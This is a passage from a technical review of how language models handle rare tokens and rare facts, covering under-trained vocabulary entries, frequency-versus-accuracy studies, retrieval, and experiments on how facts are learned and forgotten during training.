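Under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary. Larger vocabularies tended to contain more of them, but Command R+ had few despite its large vocabulary. The counts are minimums because Land and Bartolo did not test every entry. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the suspicious entries they tested failed, so there were probably more among the untested entries.

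Adding phrases to a tokenizer's vocabulary instead of rarer words may reduce the number of under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers for Indian languages. The tokenizers share the first 90% of their vocabulary, but one fills the rest with the usual pieces of words and the other with sequences of several words. The model with multi-word entries had far fewer under-trained tokens, as measured by a method based on Land and Bartolo's.

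### Newer models and a way around bad tokens

Models released in 2026 still fail on many vocabulary entries. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, old and new, to repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on 12% to 20% of entries. The rate was 11.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, 13.2% for GLM-4.7-Flash and 13.8% for Gemma 4 31B. These three models failed to repeat 6.8%, 7.9% and 8.3% of entries, respectively.

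Tang and colleagues found that 9.1% of vocabulary entries in Llama 3.1 8B failed the repetition task, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 0.43% in Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary. This difference does not mean that the problem has grown since 2024, because the studies used different criteria. Tang and colleagues counted any single wrong repetition, whereas Land and Bartolo required a probability below 1% on every prompt.

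Rarity doesn't explain all the failures. Llama 3.1 70B failed on 28% fewer entries than the 8B model, although both have the same vocabulary. Some of the failures probably reflect the smaller model's weaker spelling and counting.

Tang and colleagues developed a repair for failing tokens that changes neither the text nor the model's parameters. For each failing token, their program looks for other vocabulary entries that spell out the same string. When the token appears in a user's text, the program replaces it with those entries before the model reads it. On average, this fixed 85% of the failing tokens. The model also predicted the text after the replaced token slightly better, with a 3.8% lower loss over the next 32 tokens. In most cases, then, the model could handle the string, but not through the single token assigned to it.

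The choice of replacement matters. When Tang and colleagues undid the last merge that formed each failing token, they fixed only about 40% of the failing tokens and broke some normal ones. For example, "rastructure" is a failing token in Qwen3.8-27B, but the tokenizer needs it as an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure".

### Giving rare tokens more parameters

In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) propose changing the model instead. They note that an input embedding gets a gradient only when its token appears. In their example of training on 200 billion tokens, the rarest token appears about 1,660 times and the most common tokens about 1.66 billion times, which they describe as a million-fold gap in the gradient signal.

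The gap in the number of updates is much smaller. With batches of 16,384 tokens, training takes about 12 million steps, and an embedding changes at most once per step, however often its token appears in the batch. The most common tokens therefore get about 7,000 times as many updates as the rarest one. The argument is also based on SGD, whereas Adam compensates for much of the difference in gradient size. Still, Jaiswal and colleagues found that in a standard model with a billion parameters, the embeddings of rare tokens were smaller on average and kept shrinking during training, while those of common tokens grew.

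A standard transformer looks up a token's embedding once, at the start. TIDE adds several more tables, each with its own vector for every token, and every layer can draw on them. A small routing component in each layer controls how much each table contributes and can turn them all off. When a rare token appears, training updates its vector in every table, so each exposure changes more parameters.

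With eight extra tables and 200 billion training tokens, the loss fell by 0.70 nats on the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.07 nats on the most common tenth. In the last layer, the extra tables had a combined routing weight of about 47% for the rarest tokens and 11% for the most common ones.

The improvement does not prove that a lack of gradient was the original problem. The extra tables also add parameters and give each layer the token's identity again, and either could help with rare tokens. If the gradient were all that mattered, the benefit might have grown in proportion to the number of tables, but two tables gave about 55% of the improvement on rare tokens that 24 gave.

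## How answers depend on how often a fact appears

A fact can be rare even when every word in it is common, as with the closing time of a village library, so better handling of rare tokens would do little to help a model learn it. To find out which facts models learn, researchers question trained models and compare the answers with the measured or estimated frequency of each fact in the training data. These tests measure a model's accuracy at the end of training, not when it learned each fact.

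### Ways to count a fact

The frequency of a fact is the share of the training data that states it. This is hard to measure because writers can word the same fact in many ways, so researchers use proxies. They also don't share one definition of rare, or "long-tail", knowledge, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", whose answer is Florence. The table shows how four proxies would apply to this question.

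| Proxy | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subject count | Documents that mention Dante | Many discuss only his poetry |
| Answer count | Documents that mention Florence | Most have nothing to do with Dante |
| Co-occurrence count | Documents that mention both | Some concern his exile, not his birth |
| Page views | Visits to Dante's Wikipedia page | Reflects readers' interest, not the training text |

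Kandpal and colleagues compared three counts: the number of documents containing a question's subject, the number containing its answer, and the number containing both. All three correlated with how often models answered correctly. But among questions whose subject and answer occurred together in fewer than five documents, the subject and answer counts no longer predicted accuracy. They had correlated with it overall because common subjects and common answers also tend to occur together more often.

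Even the co-occurrence count is a rough measure of how often a fact appears. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 quiz questions and read one randomly chosen matching document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were unhelpful. A count of ten may therefore include only about three documents that state the fact.

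### Matching documents and accuracy

To get these counts, Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of text. An entity linker is a program that finds mentions of people, places and other things and matches each to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. The job took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The counts for two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, came from the models' own training data, which was part of this text.

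The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, which contains real search queries. Each prompt included four worked examples, and the models answered without supporting text, which researchers call closed-book answering.

On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) was 25% accurate on facts with about 10 matching documents and more than 55% accurate on facts with about 10,000. That is an average gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount, going from 10 documents to 100 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so each additional document helps less than the one before. On questions with more than 100,000 matching documents, the largest BLOOM model was also over four times as accurate as the smallest (560 million parameters). Trends were similar for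 the GPT-Neo models and on Natural Questions.

Each point on this curve is an average over different facts, so the curve does not track how a model learns a single fact over repeated exposures. It also cannot separate the number of exposures from the time between them, since a fact with fewer documents has longer gaps between documents. The curve has no point at zero because Kandpal and colleagues dropped every question without a matching document, thinking that most of these zeros were linking errors. It therefore does not show how many questions a model would get right by guessing.

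Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by co-occurrence count in five collections of text and found that the rankings were very similar, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. They concluded that adding more varied sources of web text would probably do little to help models learn rare facts. However, most TriviaQA facts have between 100 and 100,000 matching documents, so the rankings may agree less for facts that only a few pages mention.

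### Whether rarity causes the errors

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare facts simply because questions about them are harder. They used Natural Questions, where five people had answered some of the questions, and compared each person's answer with those of the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

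These people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the comparison shows that the rare questions were no harder to answer from a text, not that people knew more rare facts than the models did. GPT-Neo models also did no worse on rare facts when they received the right paragraph along with the question. Their accuracy fell slightly as the fact became more common, perhaps because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler.

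Neither check rules out the possibility that rare facts have answers that are harder to guess, even when the questions are easy to read. A model that knew nothing about an Italian poet might well guess Florence as the birthplace, but it would be unlikely to guess the right village if the poet came from one.

Kandpal and colleagues therefore also changed the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Then they sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of document counts, deleted every document that matched them, which removed about 30% of C4, and trained the same kind of model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents, but the two models did about equally badly on questions that originally had few.

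The experiment is good evidence that models get common facts from the documents that mention them. It is much weaker evidence about rare facts, because the first model had learned so few of them that deleting their documents could hardly lower its accuracy. The experiment also doesn't show how accuracy depends on the number of documents, because it deleted all of them. Measuring that would require versions of the training data with, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 documents about the same fact. The deleted pages also contained much other information about the same people and places, and losing that may have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

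### Popularity in place of counts

Linking entities across a whole training set takes a lot of computation, and for many models it is impossible because the developer has not released the data. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead measured a subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's place of birth. They generated the questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and deliberately included many obscure subjects.

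GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly and was generally more accurate on questions about popular subjects. The correlation between a subject's page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 and about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters.

The link between popularity and accuracy also depended on what the question asked. Accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high and hardly changed with popularity, because a name often suggests the country. When asked for a colour, models tended to answer "red". Popularity mattered more for questions about authors, directors and occupations, which are harder to guess. So some correct answers about obscure subjects were probably guesses.

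Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, asked the same kinds of question about popular and obscure subjects, which makes the comparison fairer. They ranked subjects by popularity, using votes or page views where they had them and otherwise the number of facts or publications linked to each subject. The head consists of the top-ranked subjects that together account for a third of all popularity. The torso accounts for the next third and the tail for the last. The groups differ greatly in size. In IMDb, a film database, 767 titles are in the head, 4,113 in the torso and about 7.5 million in the tail.

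The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on the 18,171 questions. The general questions come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia.

| Area | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.3% | 55.0% | 10.9% |
| Books | 22.8% | 24.3% | 16.9% |
| Academic research | 15.8% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| General | 47.6% | 36.5% | 27.3% |
| All | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |

GPT-4 did better on obscure subjects in the general set than on the most prominent ones in academic research. Subjects are ranked as prominent relative to others in their area, and even a leading researcher may appear in far less text than the subject of a minor Wikipedia entry.

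The low scores for the head are more surprising. GPT-4 correctly answered only 46% of questions about the most popular tenth of head subjects. Sun and colleagues had told the models to reply "unsure" when they were not confident, which lowered the scores somewhat. But popular subjects also have many obscure facts. For example, few people who write about a famous film mention who did its visual effects.

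*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers some evidence for this explanation. Li compared how often models gave the correct name of a university, museum, bridge or similar entity with how often they correctly said when it was founded or opened, and measured each entity's prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on it.

| Language editions | Correct on names | Correct on years |
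|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Accuracy on names kept rising with prominence, but accuracy on years went from 53% for the middle group to 47% for the most prominent entities. The top group has only 39 questions, so this drop may be chance. Li suggests that how well a model learns a fact depends on how many documents state that particular fact. Founding years of academic journals were easier than the journals' prominence would predict, perhaps because publication dates appear in many bibliographies. Founding dates of towns, which often appear only in the history section of a single article, were harder.

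Page views were a better proxy than language editions. Across all 557 Wikidata questions, the number of editions correlated with the models' success at 0.50. For the 78 questions with page-view data, the correlation for page views was 0.77, and adding the number of editions did not improve the prediction. Common names complicate any such measure. At similar citation counts, models identified researchers with common East Asian names 23% of the time and those with unique names 45% of the time. Li did not count documents in any training set, so the link between these patterns and the frequency of individual facts is an inference.

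### The estimate of a quintillion parameters

Mallen and colleagues found that larger models did better on popular subjects but hardly any better on obscure ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the best version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with model size, but so slowly that they were similarly pessimistic about how much larger models would help.

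"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" plots BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of the model's size, using only the questions in Natural Questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. A straight line fits the points closely (R² = 0.98). Extending the line suggests that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match the accuracy of people or of a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion (10¹⁵) as its example, a thousand times fewer. The lines for other models and question sets had different slopes, which may explain the discrepancy, but the paper does not give this explanation.

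This forecast would be unreliable even if the line fit the data perfectly. The largest BLOOM model was about 300 times the size of the smallest, but the line extends to a model more than 5 million times the size of the largest. The forecast also assumes that only model size changes. Developers can also train on more text or repeat the same text more often, and Kandpal and colleagues suggested extra passes as a way to help models memorize more. The target was also demanding, because the people had the answer in front of them.

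The straight-line assumption is doubtful. Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so the true curve probably flattens at both ends. If BLOOM's scores on rare facts came from the shallow lower part of an S-shaped curve, a line through them would overestimate the model size needed. The tiny gains on the least popular PopQA questions would also fit an S-shaped curve.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted a curve of this shape. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference by how well it matched a real publication. For 16 models with known sizes, they modelled the average score q, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

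$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\log_{10}P \,+\, b\log_{10}S \,+\, c)}},$$

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores. In a simpler straight-line fit, ten times as many parameters added between 0.22 and 0.24 to the score in three of the four model families, while ten times as many publications added about 0.08. At those rates, a model two to three times as large would make up for a topic ten times as rare.

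That is far more encouraging than a quintillion parameters, but the task is easier. It didn't specify which references to give, and a topic with more publications has more correct answers. The number of publications on a topic therefore doesn't measure how often the training data states any one fact.

### Recent models without search

Models from 2026 can answer many factual questions that BLOOM could not have answered. Li tested 201 models on seven tiers of difficulty, with questions about, for example, the founding year of a little-known sports club, or a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li drew the questions for the upper tiers from databases and deliberately included obscure subjects.

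Li assigned questions to tiers using six reference models of increasing ability. Tier 6 contains questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly but Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, did not. Tier 7 contains questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro also missed. The tiers therefore measure how difficult questions are for models, which is only loosely related to how often a fact appears.

| Model | Correct in tier 6 |
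|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 46.4% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without reasoning | 16.5% |

In tier 7, the best models scored between 22% and 28%. Li's first version reported scores near zero there because it subtracted points for wrong answers. Li dropped the penalty after Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) independently checked the work in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. Some of the tier 7 score comes from lucky guesses and from a few questions that were too easy for the tier.

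A model can score low on facts it has learned. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in tier 5, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15% and had a much higher overall score. The jump in DeepSeek V4 Pro's score when it reasons before answering also suggests that it has learned some facts it does not recall immediately.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 600,000 times fewer than a quintillion. Its result does not strictly refute the extrapolation, because Li used different questions from Kandpal and colleagues. But the result makes it hard to believe that models of a practical size cannot learn rare facts.

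Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, report even higher scores. They looked for facts in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, and kept cases where sources conflict. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. Their test has 1,094 such questions. A model succeeds completely on a question if it gives both versions.

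Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave both versions on 52% of the questions, gave one version on another 45%, and failed on 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had similar results. Small models failed far more often. The Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters failed on 81% of the questions, compared with 8.5% for the one with 397 billion.

A failure rate of 2% does not mean that the best models know nearly every rare fact, because Pan and colleagues kept a question only if they could confirm both answers in independent authoritative sources such as Wikipedia. This excludes any fact that only one page mentions. The questions they kept include some about well-known facts, such as Mother Teresa's birthday, even if the page the fact came from is obscure.

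The test is more informative about frequency because both answers concern the same subject and the same detail. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each version in a public web collection. Models failed outright about 10 percentage points less often when support for the more common version was one standard deviation higher. They gave both versions about 15 points more often when support for the less common version was higher. The subject's popularity can't easily explain this second result, because the analysis held support for the more common version fixed. The result suggests that the frequency of the particular claim matters, although the models' training data may have contained different numbers of documents.

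The most recent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a closed-book test of specialist knowledge in areas such as law and medicine. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. GPT-5.5 led an earlier version of the ranking with 57%. The test does not sort its questions by how often each fact appears, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from the rarest facts.

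### Retrieval

A model that has not learned a fact can look it up. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the question, so the model only has to read the answer. Kandpal and colleagues found that three paragraphs from a simple keyword search improved GPT-Neo's accuracy at every document count, and most of all on rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and retrieved text beat GPT-3 without it. Across the whole of PopQA, retrieval corrected GPT-3 on 17% of the questions but made a correct answer wrong on 10%, usually because the search had found the wrong passage. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, tested a search program that compares meanings instead of keywords. Its top ten passages included the answer for 80% of PopQA questions about frequent subjects but only 52% of those about rare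 ones. Further training on questions about rare subjects raised the rate for rare subjects to 75%. On BrowseComp, a set of questions designed to require searching, the current model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 20.4% from memory and gained another 49.4 points with search, according to *LiveBrowseComp* (2026). However, *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) documents cases in which models had access to up-to-date information and failed to use it.

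## How exposure builds a fact and forgetting erodes it

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a language model learns facts during training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, they invented facts, inserted them into the model's training at known steps, and measured its predictions after every step.

### Inserting invented facts

The models were versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. OLMo's developers have published copies of the models from many points in training, along with the exact order of the training data. Chang, Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars. They then resumed OLMo's original training and replaced a small part of certain batches with these passages. Forty passages appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in the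 same words, and 40 appeared ten times in different words. Repeats came 100 steps apart, and ordinary training then continued for 1,500 steps.

The tests were sentences with the last few words missing. In one passage, Mars undergoes political reform under a leader called Zorgon, and the test measures the log probability the model gives to "Zorgon's leadership" as the ending. Some test sentences came word for word from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements.

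Each exposure raised the log probability within 50 steps. The peak came after a delay because Adam carries part of each gradient over into later steps. The log probability then fell as the model trained on other text, until the next exposure raised it again. The increase was largest for copied sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combinations.

The first exposure produced the largest jump in log probability, and later ones produced jumps of roughly equal size, so each later exposure multiplied the probability by roughly the same factor. The model could therefore need many exposures to a fact before the right answer became more likely than the alternatives, even if every exposure helped. Chang, Park and colleagues did not check when the model would have started to give the right answer.

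### How a gain fades

After the last exposure, they tracked the share R of the total gain that remained. It fell in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps t since the last peak:

$$R(t) = a\,\log_{10}\frac{\tau}{t}.$$

Here a is the decay constant and τ is the number of steps after which nothing would remain. Each tenfold increase in t removes the same share, a, so the model forgets as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. (The paper calls this a power law, but a straight line against log t is logarithmic decay.)

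The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of training. The last two columns convert τ into billions of tokens.

| Test sentence | a, same words | a, varied words | τ, same words | τ, varied words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 0.25 | 0.21 | 105 | 234 |
| Paraphrased | 0.25 | 0.23 | 95 | 87 |
| Combined | 0.20 | 0.15 | 209 | 759 |

Repeating a passage in the same words gave larger initial gains than varying the wording on all three kinds of test, but the model also forgot faster. By 1,000 steps after the last exposures, the gains were about the same. Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that this is one reason removing duplicate pages from training data improves models.

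### The learnability threshold

If a fact appears at regular intervals longer than τ, the model loses everything it gained from one exposure before the next. It starts from the same point each time, so further training doesn't help. The longest interval that still allows learning is called the learnability threshold. Such a threshold would explain why models answer so few questions about facts with only a few matching documents.

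For the paraphrased sentences with varied wording, the paper's table gives the base-10 logarithm of τ as 10.94, so τ is 87 billion tokens, or about 20,800 steps with OLMo's batches of 4.2 million tokens. Under the formula with a = 0.23, 53% of the gain remains after 100 steps, 26% after 1,500 and none after 20,800. In training on 2 trillion tokens, a fact would have to appear at least 23 times, evenly spaced, to keep the gaps between appearances within τ.

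The figure of 20,800 steps is an extrapolation. The measurements stop about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, when roughly a quarter of the gain remained, and the line has to be extended to 14 times that many steps to reach zero. If forgetting levels off before then, there is no threshold. The estimate is also very sensitive to the slope. For the same test, the decay constants at the three stages of training were 0.20, 0.23 and 0.21, but the estimates of τ were 275, 87 and 295 billion tokens. Chang, Park and colleagues offer the threshold as a hypothesis and add that its true value may differ from these estimates and probably varies with the type of fact.

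Even if the fitted curve is right, a gap shorter than the threshold may not be enough. As a rough illustration, if the gains from separate exposures add up and each fades along the curve above, four exposures 5,000 steps apart leave only 25% of a single exposure's gain just before the fifth. The total then stops rising because the older exposures have faded completely. Four exposures 500 steps apart leave 117%, and the total eventually levels off at about 390%. The rarer fact keeps much less from the same four exposures, and its ceiling is 15 times lower.

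In the quadratic model of gradient descent, common and rare tokens needed the same number of exposures. Each token's parameter changed only when that token occurred, so there was no forgetting. In a real network, however, facts share parameters, and training on other text can undo what the model has learned about them.

### Batch size and stage of training

Chang, Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048. Each exposure then had a larger immediate effect, as expected when a passage makes up 16 times as much of its batch. But the decay constant in the worked example rose from 0.23 to 0.32, and τ dropped from 87 billion tokens to 2.5 billion. They conclude that large batches help a model retain rare facts.

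Most of that drop comes from the change of unit, because smaller batches take more steps to process the same amount of text. Counted in steps, τ roughly halved, from about 20,800 to 9,400. Still, a fact's frequency determines how many tokens separate its exposures, and measured in tokens, the smaller batches were much worse. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also reset the optimizer's running averages in the small-batch runs.

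The average jump per exposure did not grow across models that had already seen about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. It was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. The model from the last stage forgot passages repeated in the same words more slowly, but this advantage disappeared when all three models trained with the same step size η. A smaller η late in training therefore seems to slow forgetting.

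This seems to conflict with LT-Swap, the test of rare words, in which models trained on more text did better on words they had seen equally often. But the larger LT-Swap training set had 100 million words, while the youngest OLMo model had already seen more than a thousand times as much text. The benefit of each exposure may grow early in training and then level off.

### Frequency, timing and wording in Wikipedia

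Exposure to real facts is harder to measure than exposure to invented facts inserted at fixed intervals, because real facts recur irregularly and under different names. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked every mention of a person, place or other entity they could identify in English Wikipedia, then trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on it. They identified mentions using Wikipedia's own links and automatic methods that resolve names and indirect references, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills in an article about an American football player. They can therefore list the training steps in which both the subject and the answer of a fact appeared.

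Researchers tested a billion-parameter model on the PopQA questions every 20,000 training steps. They counted a fact as learned if the model's answer went from wrong to right between successive tests, and as forgotten if it went from right to wrong. The model did better overall on facts it saw often. But it learned 8% of the facts it saw only 1 to 10 times between tests, and forgot 5.2% of those it saw more than 1,000 times.

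The rare facts the model learned do not refute the threshold. One to ten exposures in 20,000 steps means average gaps of 2,000 to 20,000 steps, and many of those gaps are within the estimates from OLMo. The forgotten common facts are harder to explain, because each appeared at least once every 20 steps on average. Short gaps evidently do not guarantee that a model keeps giving the right answer. Some of these reversals may be minor, since a small change in probability can flip an answer. A model can also forget only what it has learned, so common facts have more chances to count as forgotten.

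The same number of exposures can also have different effects at different points in training, and the best time depends on the kind of fact. The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the step size was smallest. Learning peaked between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for questions about which country something is in, but between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for questions about religion.

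Gottesman and colleagues also compared passages that name both entities with those that use a pronoun or a description, such as "the 47th president" for Donald Trump. Among facts with more than 10 exposures, those the model answered correctly tended to have a larger share of passages naming both entities, and the gap was widest above 1,000 exposures. Every passage about the rarest facts named both entities, so the form of mention cannot explain which of those facts the model learned. The link is only a correlation, because nobody rewrote the passages to test whether naming both entities helps the model learn.

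### Varied wording

A rare fact often appears in only one wording, because every copy comes from the same page. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested how much this matters using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, including the person's birthplace, university and employer. They trained models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

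When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6% correctly. Rewording alone, with five versions in a fixed order, raised accuracy to 41%, and shuffling alone, with the same sentences in five different orders, raised it to 70%.

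Extra exposures did not make up for the lack of variety. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after seeing each person's single biography 1,350 times. Allen-Zhu and Li examined its internal representations and found that it had tied each fact to the preceding text instead of to the person's name. It had in effect learned that someone with a certain birth date and university works for a certain company. Shuffling the sentences in the biographies breaks this link between a fact and the text before it.

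They then added 100,000 other people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. The original people kept their single biographies, but accuracy on questions about them rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary Wikipedia and book text did not have this effect, so the extra text has to be similar. Varied writing about common subjects can therefore make a model much better at using what it reads about rare ones.

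This may also be why varied wording made less difference in the OLMo experiment. OLMo had already been trained on billions of words about real people and places, many of them described in several ways, so it could probably attach a new fact to a name from a single wording. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, by contrast, had been trained only on the biographies.

### The plateau before recall

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted these biographies to follow learning step by step. They wrote 25 sentence patterns for each kind of fact and held back five of them for each person, so the model had to predict facts about that person in patterns it had never seen used for them.

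Learning went through three stages. The model first learned general statistics, such as which cities are possible birthplaces. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time, at the lowest level possible without knowing facts about individuals. Finally, it began to learn facts about particular people.

The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Everyone was equally common, so doubling the population halved how often each person appeared, but the plateau also lasted about twice as many steps. The model had therefore seen each person about the same number of times when the plateau ended, regardless of population size.

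During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the person's name, which it needs to predict their employer. Its attention to the name rose throughout the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model while forcing it to use the attention patterns of one that had already finished the plateau, and the new model had no plateau. They argue that without attention to the name, the errors in a prediction do not reach the name efficiently, so the model has trouble linking the fact to the person.

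The early exposures therefore help build a mechanism that the model uses for every fact of the same kind. OLMo had presumably built such mechanisms before the experiment with invented facts began, which would explain why its predictions improved after a single exposure. The plateau also partly explains the benefit of including celebrities in the training data, because a model can build the mechanism from people who appear often and then use it for people who appear rarely.

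### Whether uneven data helps

Zucchet and colleagues next made some people appear more often than others in the data, following a power law. The plateau was shortest when the exponent α was between 0.6 and 0.8, which is somewhat less uneven than Zipf's law. After the plateau, uneven data was a disadvantage because the rarest people took the longest to learn and a test of total knowledge counts everyone equally. The best distribution therefore depended on the length of training, and more uneven data worked better for shorter runs or larger populations.

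The researchers also tried changing the distribution during training. They trained the model first on a small group of people, which shortened the plateau, and then on everyone equally. The model learned more this way than with any fixed distribution they tried, especially when there were many people to learn about.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* that uneven data slowed the learning of a different task. They trained models with 163 million parameters to decide, for example, which of two countries is larger. The models first chose the country that appeared more often in training, then favoured whichever came first or last in the question, and only later used the actual areas. When they made all the countries about equally frequent, the first phase weakened and the models learned the correct method sooner.

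Chan and colleagues say the biography experiment showed that balanced data shortens the plateau, but it showed that balanced data lengthens it. This is still compatible with the result from the country task. Recalling someone's employer requires a general mechanism, which a model can learn from a few people who appear often in the data. In the country task, a model can use frequency as a shortcut, because larger countries tend to appear more often in text (the correlation between the logarithms of area and frequency is 0.62). Uneven data can therefore help a model learn a useful mechanism sooner or lead it to learn a bad one.

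The same order of phases largely appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although the two smallest never learned to compare areas. In the small-model experiment, balancing the countries also meant choosing different passages, and the changed content may have contributed to the faster learning.

### Adding facts to a finished model

Forgetting is more severe when a developer trains a finished model on new facts alone. In the biography experiments, fine-tuning on new people damaged the model's knowledge of the old ones, mostly in the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly. The attention patterns stayed stable, and Zucchet and colleagues trace the loss mainly to the feed-forward layers, where new associations overwrite old ones.

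*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) found similar interference with real text. The researchers continued training three models on updated versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places, and tested the models after every pass. The loss fell steadily, but the models kept gaining and losing facts, and longer training did not stop this. When the smallest model was trained for 100 passes on just the 100 main pages, its factual recall peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed, even though it was still seeing each fact again at very short intervals.

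They conclude that how often a subject appeared in the original training strongly affects whether a model can learn new facts about it. They counted a subject as learned if the model averaged at least 60% on ten questions, where the score is the share of words in the correct answer that the model produced. By this rule, the models learned few of the rare subjects. But the average scores suggest a different conclusion. The table shows them before the extra training and at the best point during it.

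| Model | Frequent subjects | Rare subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49% → 56% | 33% → 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 63% | 44% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% → 50% | 22% → 33% |

Scores on rare subjects rose by about as many points as scores on frequent ones. This suggests that fewer rare subjects passed the 60% threshold mainly because their scores started roughly 16 points lower.

### The number of exposures a rare fact needs

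In the OLMo experiment, each exposure after the first raised the log probability by about the same amount, and there was no sign that a model learns less from a single exposure because a fact is rare. Rare facts are at a disadvantage because the model has more time to forget them between exposures. If gains fade as the fitted curve predicts, the model needs more exposures, as well as more steps, to learn a rare fact. But Chang, Park and colleagues always left 100 steps between repeats. A direct test would give the model the same number of exposures at different intervals, and none of these experiments did that.

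Another approach is to give every fact the same exposures at the same intervals and see which ones the model learns first. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 medical terms and their identifiers in a standard catalogue, where ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. Each pass through the data included every pair in five phrasings. They recorded the first pass after which the model gave the right identifier and analysed the results with survival analysis, a statistical method for studying the time until an event. The model knew 2.8% of the pairs at the start and had learned 71.9% after 20 passes. A fact counted as learned from its first correct answer, even if the model later forgot it.

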